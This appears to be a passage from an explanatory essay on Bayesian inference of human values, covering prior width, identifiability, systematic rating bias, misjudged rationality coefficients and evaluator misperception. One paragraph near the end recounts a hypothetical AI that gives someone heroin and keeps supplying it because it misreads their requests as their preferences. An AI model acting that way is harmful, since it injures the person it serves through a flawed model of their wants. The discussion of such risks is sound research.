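where θ̂ is the peak and p̂ is the probability of choosing A if θ equals θ̂. Each term in the sum is the gap between what the person did and what the estimate predicts, so it lies between −1 and 1. It follows that n choices can move the peak at most nβτ² from the prior mean. The posterior mean obeys the same limit, because its distance from m is βτ² times the posterior average of the same sum.

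With β = 1, each choice can move the narrow learner's estimate by at most 0.25 and the wide learner's by at most 9. Ratings have no such limit under a normal prior. A single rating of 20 would move the narrow learner from 0 to 1.18, and a rating of 200 would move it to 11.8. A person can't show that kind of emphasis in a choice, which protects the learner from wild answers but also makes it slower to correct a first guess that is badly wrong.

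The estimate usually moves much less than the limit because the size of the move depends on how surprising the choice is. Both learners start with an estimate of 0, which implies that the person will choose privacy half the time. One choice for privacy moves the narrow learner's estimate to 0.12 and the wide learner's to 1.56. Later choices for privacy are less surprising and move the estimate less. The limit would allow the narrow learner to reach the true value of 2 after eight choices, but it actually needs 68 choices for privacy in a row.

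The table shows where the posterior peaks after ten choices. The chances are those for a person whose true value is 2.

| Choices for privacy, out of ten | Chance | Narrow prior | Wide prior | No prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 0.78 | 3.28 | Infinite |
| 9 | 38% | 0.62 | 1.97 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 23% | 0.46 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| 7 | 8% | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The narrow learner's estimate averages 0.59 over all possible outcomes, compared with 0.77 after ten ratings. It stays below 0.8 even when every choice is for privacy.

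The narrow learner needs 16 ratings to halve its initial error, whatever the size of that error. When it learns from choices, larger initial errors take more choices to halve. If the person chooses privacy at exactly the rate the model predicts, the narrow learner needs about 27 choices to halve its error when the true value is 2, and about 145 when it is 5. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 320 choices when the true value is 2 and 4,200 when it is 5, compared with 144 ratings in either case.

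How much this matters depends on how the learner uses the estimate. If it puts θ at 4.5 when the true value is 5, it predicts that the person will choose the private setting 98.9% of the time instead of 99.3%, a difference too small to notice. But if a new setting offers the same privacy with a further loss of convenience worth 4.7, the learner will wrongly conclude that the person would not want it.

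Demonstrations have a similar limit. For a single weight, the 1 in the formula becomes the range of the relevant feature over everything the person could have done. If one route passes ten metres further from a crowd than another, choosing it can move the estimated weight on distance up to ten times as far as if the routes differed by one metre.

### When every answer is the same

A person with a true value of 2 has a 28% chance of choosing privacy ten times out of ten, and a person with a true value of 5 has a 94% chance. Unanimous answers are therefore common among people with the strongest preferences.

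Ten choices for privacy out of ten are evidence against low values of θ but not against high ones. Their probability is p¹⁰, which keeps rising towards 1 as θ grows, so without a prior the best-fitting value of θ is infinite. Fang and colleagues trace the general condition for a finite estimate to a 1957 result by Ford. When people compare many options, the best-fitting utilities are finite only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other. With only two options, each must have won at least once.

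A prior solves the problem because its density falls as θ grows, so the posterior always has a finite peak. But the prior then determines how large the estimate is. After the same ten choices for privacy, the posterior peaks at 0.78 under the narrow prior, at 3.28 under the wide one and at 5.2 under a normal prior of width 10. The choices are evidence against low values of θ, but they hardly distinguish 5 from 10.

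With choices, it also matters whether we summarize the posterior by its peak or its mean. With ratings and a normal prior, the posterior is symmetrical, so the two are equal. After ten choices for privacy, the wide learner's posterior has a long tail of high values, and its mean is 3.96, well above its peak. The prior's width still makes a large difference after a hundred choices for privacy and none for convenience, when the posterior peaks at 2.29 under the narrow prior and 5.16 under the wide one.

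### A wide prior is not neutral

When learning from choices, a developer who picks a very wide prior in order to assume as little as possible makes the strong assumption that most people almost never change their answer. Someone chooses the same option more than 99% of the time if θ is above 4.6 or below −4.6, and a normal prior centred at 0 with a width of 10 puts 65% of its probability in those two regions.

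Normal priors centred at 0 start to favour extreme choice probabilities at modest widths. If βτ is below about 1.4 (the square root of 2), the most likely choice probability under the prior is 50%. Above that, the distribution has two peaks, which move towards 0% and 100% as the prior widens.

The next table compares several prior widths for a person whose true value is 2. The errors are mean squared errors of the posterior peak, and the last column gives the same error for ratings.

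| Prior width | Prior probability of choosing one option over 99% of the time | Estimate after ten choices for privacy | Error after ten choices | Error after ten ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost 0% | 0.78 | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.65 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 13% | 3.28 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 65% | 5.2 | 3.24 | 0.40 |
| No prior | Not defined | Infinite | Infinite | 0.40 |

When the learner sees choices instead of ratings, a prior width of 10 gives a larger error than a width of 0.5, even though the narrower prior gives almost no probability to the true value. Nearly all of the extra error comes from the 28% of cases in which the person chooses privacy every time and the learner greatly overestimates the preference. A wider prior would work better for a person with a true value of 5, so the best width depends on how strong people's preferences are likely to be.

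A developer can instead put the prior on the choice probability. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) gives a uniform distribution as an example of an uninformative prior on the probability that a person prefers one response to another. With β = 1, this corresponds to a bell-shaped prior on θ with a standard deviation of about 1.8, much narrower than a developer trying to be neutral about θ might pick. After ten choices for privacy, the posterior on θ peaks at 2.4.

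A prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on the other, so neither scale is fully neutral. The same problem arises with demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that, in some environments, a flat prior over reward functions is not flat over the behaviours they lead to. This holds both for demonstrators who behave optimally and for those who follow the model used in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. A developer who chooses a flat prior over rewards in such an environment unintentionally favours some behaviours over others.

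Formal requirements for a good prior don't settle the width. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite four that an earlier analysis proposed for the Bradley–Terry model:

- Swapping the options should leave the prior unchanged.
- Swapping wins and losses should leave it unchanged too.
- Its total probability should be finite, so that it can add up to one.
- Removing an option from the comparison should not change the prior for the rest.

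Some commonly used priors violate at least one of these requirements. Independent normal priors on the options' utilities meet all four, but they do so at any width, even 10, so the requirements don't determine the width. To set it, a developer can estimate what share of users would choose the same option 99 times out of 100, and pick a width that gives roughly that share. The first requirement rules out favouring one option from the start, so a developer with good evidence that most users prefer privacy should deliberately violate it.

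### Experiments with wrong priors

An early test used facial reactions instead of deliberate choices. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi that earned money for them. The taxi gained $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. A neural network learned to estimate from a person's face which of the three events had just happened. A learner that didn't know the rewards started with a prior over the six possible rankings of the three objects, then used these estimates to infer the ranking.

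Cui and colleagues tried six priors and repeated the inference 100 times, drawing reactions at random from recordings held back from training. With enough reactions, the learner recovered the correct ranking in four of the six cases. The six included a uniform prior, so four in six is not the success rate for misleading priors. The hardest prior to overcome gave a probability of 0.9 to the second-best ranking, which correctly placed passengers first but swapped roadblocks and parked cars. Priors that favoured the exact reverse of the correct ranking were easier to overcome, even though that ranking is further from the truth.

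The likely reason is that people reacted to the two bad events in nearly the same way. When Cui and colleagues plotted how often gestures such as frowns and head shakes occurred around each event, the patterns for roadblocks and parked cars were "strikingly similar" in most cases. Under the hardest prior, the correct ranking starts with a probability of 0.02, so the odds against it are 45 to 1. The two rankings would become equally likely after about ten reactions if each multiplied the odds in favour of the correct one by 1.5 on average, but only after almost eighty if each multiplied them by 1.05.

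This explanation is an interpretation, because the experiment varied the prior but not how easily the events could be told apart. However, live trials with ten new observers are consistent with it. In three of them, the learner's belief settled on the correct ranking and the same second-best one. Cui and colleagues advise starting from a uniform prior unless there is a reason for another. A uniform prior is straightforward to define over six rankings, but there is more than one way to define it for a continuous value such as θ.

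In their bandit simulations, Petriconi and colleagues tested an error in the observer's model of the chooser, rather than in its prior over the quantities it was trying to infer. The program making the choices had its own correct prior about the payoffs, with a variance of 1 for each of four options. The observer had to assume a value for that variance to convert the program's choice probabilities into beliefs. Petriconi and colleagues multiplied the assumed variance by 0.25, 0.5, 2 or 4, for one option at a time.

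Averaged over 100 runs, the errors were largest early in the 2,000 rounds and generally shrank afterwards, because the program's prior counts for less as data accumulate. If payoffs have a noise variance of 1, an observer that assumes a prior variance of 4 overestimates the program's remaining uncertainty (its posterior standard deviation) by 26% after the program has tried that option once, and by less than 2% after twenty tries. The errors were worst when the mistake was about the best option, because the observer measured every gap against that option. The observer knew the program's exact choice probabilities in every round, whereas a system learning from people sees only their choices.

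*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to the narrow and wide learners. Its system uses a user's choices between pairs of outputs to infer how much weight the user gives to each of 16 to 29 qualities of a text, such as coherence or imagery. The weights add up to one, and the prior mean gives every quality the same weight. In simulations with 10, 25 or 100 choices, Shen and colleagues drew the true weights from one prior and gave the learner another that was too narrow or too wide. They checked how often the learner's 90% intervals contained the true weights.

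| Learner's prior | Intervals that contained the true weight |
|---|---|
| Half the correct concentration (too wide) | 92–99% |
| Correct | 87–91% |
| Twice the correct concentration (too narrow) | 71–77% |

The choices did little to correct the narrow prior. In every setting tested, the intervals after the choices were 92% to 100% as wide as before. Doubling the concentration reduces the prior's standard deviation by up to about 30%, and if a bell-shaped prior were that much too narrow, its 90% intervals would contain the truth about 75% of the time with no data. So even after 100 choices, the learner was about as overconfident as the prior alone would have made it.

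Even a correct prior did not guarantee better results in use. Shen and colleagues used the inferred weights to blend specialised language models into one personalised model, which they tested on users simulated by other language models. After 100 choices, these users preferred the blend based on the posterior mean to an equal blend in 92% of decided comparisons on a task of summarising radiology reports. But on the same task, they preferred a blend based on the choices alone, with no prior, to the posterior-mean blend in 72% of decided comparisons. Perhaps equal weights were a poor first guess for these users, and the prior kept the estimates too close to that guess. After 500 choices, the preference for the no-prior blend fell to 56%, as one would expect if the prior's influence was fading. This is only indirect evidence about the prior, though, because accurate weights do not necessarily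 produce text that people like.

In tests on real choices, a good prior mean improved predictions. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) compared two normal priors on seven sets of people's choices between options such as cars, trips and credit cards. One prior was centred on zero and the other on a language model's guesses about what people would pay for each feature. Before the learner had seen any of a person's choices, the prior centred on the model's guesses predicted them better on all seven sets, by 5 to 40 percentage points.

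The language model was much less useful for setting the width. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each value, the priors were far too narrow to learn from, and the ranges had to be about 16 times wider. The limit on correction depends on the square of the prior width, so making a prior 16 times narrower divides the limit by 256. If the wide learner's prior were 16 times narrower, its limit would drop from 9 per choice to 0.035, and moving its estimate from 0 to 2 would take at least 57 choices.

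## What more data cannot correct

With enough ratings or choices, the narrow and wide learners converge on the same answer. That answer is true only if the data depend on the value in question and the learner is right about how. A million choices between phone settings reveal nothing about a preference that none of those choices involved. If every rating is one point too high and the learner doesn't allow for this, its estimate also ends up one point too high, and more ratings make it more certain of that estimate.

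### Different rewards, same behaviour

A value is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of a reward function each common kind of data identifies. In their setting, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and the reward for a move can depend on the starting state s, the action a and the state reached, s′. Usually, many reward functions fit the data equally well.

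Some of the differences between these functions are harmless. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later worth slightly less. Then

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leads to the same behaviour as R. If Φ is 5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, walking into the kitchen earns a bonus and walking out incurs a charge, and after discounting the two cancel exactly. A learner might conclude that someone who only passes through the kitchen enjoys being there. Researchers call this change potential shaping. It never alters which behaviour is best, in any environment, so a system that acts on the mistaken reward still does the right thing.

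Chance outcomes leave a more dangerous ambiguity. Suppose a driver's usual route is clear half the time and jammed the other half. Rewards of 10 for a clear run and 0 for a jam have the same average as the reverse, so both fit the driver's habit of taking that route. If a new bridge then makes the road clear 90% of the time, a learner with the right rewards values the route at 9, and one with the reversed rewards values it at 1.

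The table shows what remains open after unlimited data from a person who behaves exactly as the learner assumes.

| Kind of data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Actions of someone who always acts optimally | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Actions of a Boltzmann-rational person with known β | Potential shaping, the split of rewards among chance outcomes, and rewards for anything unreachable |
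| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes, with known β | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and rewards for anything unreachable |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length, with known β | Only rewards for impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The scale of the rewards, rewards for impossible moves, and in some environments more |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about a person's preferences than error-free ones. A person who never makes a mistake picks the private setting every time, whether θ is 2 or 5. A Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes if θ is 2, so the rate of mistakes reveals the strength of the preference. Skalse and colleagues point out that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people's mistakes follow some other pattern, the learner will infer the wrong strength.

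Most of this ambiguity is harmless if a system only acts in the environment where it learned, because the reward functions that fit the data agree on the best behaviour. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain. In a new environment, reward functions that fit the old data can disagree. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data don't determine how reward is split among an action's possible outcomes, then for any chosen expected reward, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives that value wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state reached. That condition is unnecessary when the two environments have very different reachable states, and the learned reward then depends mostly on the assumptions built into the learner.

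### Values that only the prior can settle

When two reward functions R₁ and R₂ give the data the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their odds where they started:

p(R₁ | D) / p(R₂ | D) = p(R₁) / p(R₂)

Suppose the assistant in the privacy example must also decide whether to share medical records, a choice the person has never faced. If the learner treats this preference as unrelated to the others, its posterior for the preference equals its prior. The narrow and wide learners both still estimate 0 after any number of ratings about other settings. A wider prior speeds up learning when there are data, but here it changes only the stated uncertainty, which stays at 0.5 for the narrow learner and 3 for the wide one. Without any evidence about this preference, the narrow learner therefore assigns a very high probability to the person having no strong feelings about medical records.

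Priors over rewards are usually centred on zero. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) use normal priors centred on zero for the rewards of simulated agents. They argue that it is generally safer to assume no reward in states with little information than to assume that unreachable states hold incentives. A positive prior mean would make unknown states attractive without any evidence.

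A prior mean of zero is neutral only in relation to the other rewards. Many navigation tasks give a small negative reward for every step, so a learner that assigns zero to an unvisited place will rate it above every familiar one. A learner with this prior would also treat people as indifferent to things they would hate but have never had to avoid, such as scorpions in de Font-Reaulx's bedroom.

A prior can do better by linking values. Suppose the learner has normal priors of equal width on the two privacy preferences, with a correlation of 0.8. Once the ratings establish that θ is 2, the estimate for medical records moves to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and its uncertainty falls to 60% of the original width. The learner still has no data on the medical preference, so these changes come entirely from the assumed correlation, which ratings of phone settings cannot test.

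Sometimes, too, even unlimited data can only narrow a value to a range. Suppose the software rounds every rating down to a whole number, and the learner knows only that rounding removes between 0 and 1 point on average. A person whose true value is 2 then gives rounded ratings that average 1.5, so with unlimited ratings the learner can place θ between 1.5 and 2.5. Jiang (2018), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, proves that in such cases the posterior converges to the prior restricted to the range the data allow. Applying this result here assumes that the learner treats every amount of rounding as equally likely. The narrow prior falls steeply across that range, so the narrow learner's estimate ends at 1.64, while the wide prior is nearly flat there and gives 1.98.

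A developer who distrusts the prior can ignore it within the range. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the feedback and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss. In the rounding example that is the midpoint, 2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.5. The worst-case loss also measures how inadequate the feedback is for the task. But the method gives up real knowledge about people, and it offers no protection where nothing limits the range.

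### More varied data

Data from new situations can identify values that more data from the old situation cannot. Villin and Dimitrakakis studied this with agents who care about each other. In a group of n agents, agent i acts on the reward

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' r)

where rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself and λᵢ is its altruism, which is negative if it enjoys harming others. A cook who passes the onions may like helping or may simply like passing onions, and watching the same team for longer doesn't settle which. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching each agent in two sufficiently different groups does settle it. Altruism is then identified exactly, and each agent's own reward is identified up to an added constant. One extra agent is enough to form the groups.

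In one experiment, groups of three agents played randomly generated games, and the learner received 200 demonstrations in total. On a scale where 1 is the error of random guessing, the best method's error in estimating altruism was 0.35 when all the demonstrations came from one group and 0.02 when they came from four. The proof assumes that agents know each other's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone, and neither assumption is quite true of people.

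Skalse and colleagues similarly find that two kinds of feedback that leave different ambiguities always identify more together than either does alone. Within one environment, however, most kinds leave much the same ambiguities, so the researchers suggest collecting data from several environments.

### Ratings that all lean the same way

Systematic error makes a value unidentified even when the person talks about nothing else. Let each rating be

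rating = θ + c + noise

where c is the same in every rating. Unlimited ratings reveal only the sum θ + c. Ratings that average 3 fit a person with θ = 3 who rates accurately, and equally well a person with θ = 2 who rates everything one point too high.

Suppose the learner allows for this with a normal prior on c, centred on 0 with width ω, and treats c as unrelated to θ. Write S for the sum that the ratings reveal. Given S, the error c must equal S − θ, so the posterior density of θ is proportional to

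exp(−(θ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(S − θ)²/2ω²)

This is the same expression that a single rating of S would produce if its noise had a standard deviation of ω. However many ratings the person gives, together they are worth no more than that one rating. Completing the square as before gives the limits:

posterior mean → m + τ²/(τ² + ω²) × (θ + c − m)

posterior variance → τ²ω²/(τ² + ω²)

If ω = 1, the true value is 2 and the ratings in fact have no systematic error, the narrow learner's estimate starts at 0 and levels off at only 0.4, while the wide learner's levels off at 1.8. Both get most of the way there quickly, averaging 0.30 and 1.73 after ten ratings.

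The narrow learner stops so early because its prior makes a large θ a much less plausible explanation for high ratings than a systematic error of a point or two, so it attributes most of the gap to c. Its posterior width settles at 0.45, which leaves the true value 3.6 widths from its estimate. When the narrow learner assumed the ratings had no systematic error, its overconfidence wore off after a thousand or so ratings, but now it persists however many ratings the learner sees.

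The table gives the estimate each learner ends with after unlimited ratings, when the true value is 2.

| Prior on θ | Allowance for systematic error | Ratings accurate (c = 0) | Ratings one point high (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow or wide, centred on 0 | None | 2 | 3 |
| Narrow, centred on 0 | ω = 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Wide, centred on 0 | ω = 1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Narrow, centred on 2 | ω = 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
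| Wide, centred on 2 | ω = 1 | 2 | 2.9 |

If the ratings are one point too high and the learner does not allow for this, its estimate converges to 3 instead of the true value of 2, whatever its prior width, and its stated uncertainty shrinks towards zero. The narrow learner's average estimate reaches 2 at the 32nd rating and then keeps rising, so each new rating after that tends to make it less accurate. By about the 70th rating, its typical 95% interval no longer contains the true value.

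With a good first guess, a narrow prior becomes an advantage. Centred on 2, it lets through only a fifth of the systematic error and ends at 2.2, while the wide prior lets through nine tenths and ends at 2.9. The general rule follows from rearranging the limit:

final error = ω²/(τ² + ω²) × b + τ²/(τ² + ω²) × c

The final error is a weighted average of the prior bias and the systematic error, and it doesn't depend on the number of ratings. A narrower prior puts more weight on the prior bias and less on the systematic error, which helps if the developer's guess about people is more accurate than people's ratings of themselves.

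Data from many users doesn't determine how to weight the prior mean against a user's ratings. If users' values vary with standard deviation τ and their systematic errors with standard deviation ω, their long-run average ratings vary with variance τ² + ω². A variance of 1.25 could come from τ = 0.5 and ω = 1, in which case the learner should move 20% of the way from the prior mean towards a user's ratings, or from τ = 1 and ω = 0.5, in which case it should move 80% of the way. Both pairs of widths predict the same ratings across the population.

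### When evaluators misjudge what happened

People who give feedback on a system's behaviour can be wrong about what the system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it. A learner that assumes the evaluators saw correctly will infer that people want the hand in front of the ball, and more feedback from the same camera will strengthen that inference.

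Lang and Forré propose crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. In their model, the true worth of a piece of behaviour is the sum over its features of

(how much of the feature is present) × (how much the person values it)

and the feedback is the same sum with "how much the evaluator believes is present" in place of the first factor. If the learner knows the evaluator's beliefs, the feedback gives it a set of linear equations for the person's values.

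The equations don't always have a single solution. If evaluators mistake every hand in front of the ball for a grasp, their feedback depends on how much they value a grasp and not on how much they value a near miss. The estimated value of a near miss then stays at its prior value. Lang and Forré prove that the solution is unique when the evaluators' beliefs, across everything they observe, vary enough to span all the combinations of features that can occur. A second camera that sometimes showed the near misses would therefore help.

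In practice nobody has an exact list of what an evaluator believes. Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model of those beliefs works if it is general enough to include the true one and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such models from large pretrained networks. The work is theoretical, and they leave testing the idea to future research.

### Separating values from irrationality

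A more ambitious learner might try to infer people's values and their failings at the same time. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never separate the two. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the possibly biased process that turns the reward function into actions. The learner sees only the actions, and any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces them, even if that planner ignores the reward.

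Take someone who always picks private settings. Perhaps they value privacy and choose sensibly. But the same behaviour would come from:

- a person who cares about nothing and picks private settings mechanically
- a person whose only wish is to perform exactly the actions they perform
- a person who hates privacy and always picks what they like least

Many combinations of values and biases predict a person's behaviour perfectly, so no amount of behavioural data can tell them apart. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. A system that acts on a reward function inferred from behaviour alone can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

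Scientists often resolve such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that it favours the wrong candidates. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The absurd explanations add only a few short instructions to that, so they are close to the minimum length. A realistic explanation must also specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies, including why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The person who wants the opposite of everything and always fails to get it is hardly more complicated than the realistic one, since the two descriptions differ only by a pair of minus signs.

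The claim about minus signs has been proved, given a reasonable programming language. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that realistic explanations are much longer than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions.

The choice model has the same problem. The probability of choosing privacy depends only on the product βθ, so β = 1 with θ = 2 predicts the same choices as β = −1 with θ = −2. If a learner starts with a 99% probability that β is positive and a prior on θ centred on 0, that probability is still exactly 99% after a million choices.

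Hardly anybody would accept that people reliably choose what they like least, and developers assume that β is positive. Making this assumption is also the best reply to the argument. People judge each other's wishes and weaknesses all the time and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and hope that a few such assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, will be enough for a machine to infer the rest. A machine that asks people what they want still needs normative assumptions, because an answer is behaviour too, and the machine has to assume something about how answers relate to values.

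The essay *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* concludes that a prior over values is of little use alone. The learner needs a joint prior over what people value and how they behave, and specifying how the two are connected is nearly the whole problem. In the essay's example, a system assumes that people know what they want and choose it with some noise. It could give someone heroin, see them ask for more and conclude that it had satisfied their preferences.

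A commenter replied that a system that plans and learns as a single Bayesian agent would have no reason to rig its learning in this way, since it can't expect its beliefs to move in a direction it has chosen. But the commenter accepted that the system might try heroin as a genuine experiment, misread the response and keep supplying the drug. A better learning procedure would not prevent that, because the error is in the system's assumption about how what people ask for relates to what they want.

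### How far a small error in the human model can spread

Every learner therefore needs a model of the human, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect any realistic model to contain some error. The important question is how much error the inference can tolerate.

Hong and colleagues prove that a tiny modelling error can ruin the inference. For any human model and any data set from a task with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and is likely to produce those data, but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. The squared error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two candidate rewards. The demonstrator departs from the model only in narrow windows around the actions in the data, so the departures barely change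 the demonstrator's overall behaviour but affect every observation. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because real people's biases don't depend on which of their actions someone will later record.

Their positive result rules out such constructions. It measures model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every action the same probability and grows as they diverge. The condition is that the logarithm of the probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount κ. Then

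expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/κ) × average divergence

For ratings, κ is 1/σ², which is 0.25 in the privacy example. If the ratings are one point too high on average and the learner doesn't correct for this, the divergence is c²/2σ² = 0.125. The bound is then 8 × 0.125 = 1, which equals the learner's squared error.

Model errors can distort estimates more when the data are choices, because the curvature is then β²p(1 − p), which almost vanishes when preferences are strong. If θ can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, the multiplier 2/κ rises from 8 to about 300. For example, a person might press the wrong button 2% of the time while the learner doesn't allow for slips. If θ is 2, the slips lower the share of choices for privacy from 88.1% to 86.6%, and the estimate converges to 1.86. If θ is 5, the share falls from 99.3% to 97.4% and the estimate converges to 3.6, an error ten times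 as large. Christiano and colleagues guard against this by allowing for random answers.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two specific biases, a false idea of how actions affect the world and short-sightedness. The bounds grow in proportion to the bias but can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound for false ideas about the world is 1,000 times the size of the error in those ideas. An error of 0.01 would allow a divergence of 10, so the bound would guarantee nothing useful.

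The experiments were more encouraging than the bounds. In three grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer stopping place worth 1, with lava to avoid and a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. Hong and colleagues made the person increasingly overconfident about controlling their movements, or increasingly short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the human model.

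Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner whose model assumed near-perfect piloting inferred the wrong location. As the researchers blended more of the players' real behaviour into the model, the error fell steadily.

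In all of these tests the learner inferred a single number, and the analysis assumes that the data identify the reward. When there are many unknown values and the data barely identify some of them, a small modelling error can do more damage.

### Getting the rationality coefficient wrong

A common error in the human model is a wrong β. Many systems simply set it to 1. Unlimited choices between two settings reveal how often the person chooses privacy, and therefore the product βθ. A learner that assumes a coefficient of β̂ divides by it, so

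estimate → βθ/β̂

If the true β is 1 and θ is 2, a learner that assumes β̂ = 2 converges to an estimate of 1 for θ, and one that assumes β̂ = 0.5 converges to 4. The width of the prior does not change either limit.

When the same β̂ applies to every comparison, the estimated values are all wrong by the same factor, but their order is still right. The error matters when the learner weighs these values against something it knows from another source. A learner that estimates θ at 4 will give up convenience worth 3 to protect privacy, which this person would not do.

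Treating β as unknown creates the same problem as an unknown systematic error, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Suppose the learner guesses 1 for both β and θ, with normal priors of equal width on their logarithms. If the true values are β = 1 and θ = 2, the learner divides the discrepancy equally between the two logarithms and estimates 1.41 for both parameters.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested wrong rationality coefficients with small amounts of feedback. Simulated people gave five demonstrations, comparisons or stop commands in a grid world, and the learner inferred their reward function from 1,000 candidates. Overestimating people's reliability did much more harm than underestimating it.

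A learner with a high β̂ treats mistakes as almost impossible. A person with θ = 2 will choose convenience now and then, and a learner with β̂ = 1 gives such a choice a probability of 12% if θ is 2. With β̂ = 4, the probability is 0.03%, so the learner treats a single slip as strong evidence against the true θ. A low β̂ makes the learner more cautious, and Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on that side. Their advice is about learning from a handful of answers, but with unlimited comparisons the learner gets the order of the values right whether β̂ is too high or too low.

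In another test, the learner first estimated β from the behaviour of simulated people who were asked to pursue a goal it already knew. When these people were merely noisy, this worked nearly as well as knowing the true β. It also helped with people who were short-sighted or who paid attention only to the most intense moments. It did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because the best-fitting β changed from one goal to another. Even where it helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the actual bias. For some strengths of bias, all the candidate rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well, so no choice of β could pick out the true reward.

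In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues used slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult to give. Fitting β improved learning from these demonstrations but made little difference to learning from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly anyway.

### Where a wrong model converges

A misspecified model settles on the value that makes it fit the data best, which statisticians call the pseudo-true value. For the learner that ignores a systematic error of 1, this value is 3, and the mathematics does not guarantee that it is a good guide to what the person wants.

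Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a Bayesian who suspects the model is wrong should believe the pseudo-true value anyway. They write about economic models, but their argument also applies to inferring human values. Suppose the assistant has unlimited data of three kinds about privacy. Taken at face value, ratings imply that θ is 1, choices imply 2, and the settings the person changes by hand imply 3. At least two of the three must be misleading. If the assistant gives them equal weight, the pseudo-true value is the average, 2.

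A learner becomes certain of 2 only if its prior treats errors in the human model as negligible and gives large errors a probability that falls very fast with their size. Andrews and colleagues show that the learner stays uncertain if its prior includes even a 1% chance, or any smaller nonzero chance, that the errors come from some broad distribution. Negligible errors can hardly explain a disagreement as large as 1, 2 and 3, so the posterior favors the broad distribution. The learner's final estimate and uncertainty then depend on its prior, and two learners with different beliefs about the errors will disagree permanently, even if both know the data perfectly.

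A seemingly simpler method is to limit the total size of the errors and keep every value of θ that respects the limit. Andrews and colleagues find that, strangely, this method gives a more precise answer when the evidence disagrees more. Suppose the squares of the three errors may add up to at most 3. Then θ must lie within 1 of 2 if all three kinds of evidence point to 2, but within 0.58 of 2 if they point to 1, 2 and 3.

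They instead offer an interval that widens with disagreement. For a single value and equally weighted evidence, this is the ordinary t-interval. It counts each kind of evidence as one observation, however much data that kind contains. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.5. Intervals built this way contain the true value 95% of the time, averaged over any prior in a broad class, provided that the errors average zero and are equally likely to point in any direction.

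More data cannot reveal an error that every kind of evidence shares. If a person's true concern for privacy is 2, but ratings, choices and manual settings all overstate it by one point, the learner's interval will shrink around 3. A learner with only one kind of evidence has no other kind to check it against.

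## Detecting and repairing a wrong prior

A learner with only one kind of evidence can still compare that evidence with its prior. When ratings fall far outside the range the prior predicted, statisticians call the mismatch a prior–data conflict. The learner can detect one without knowing the person's true values.

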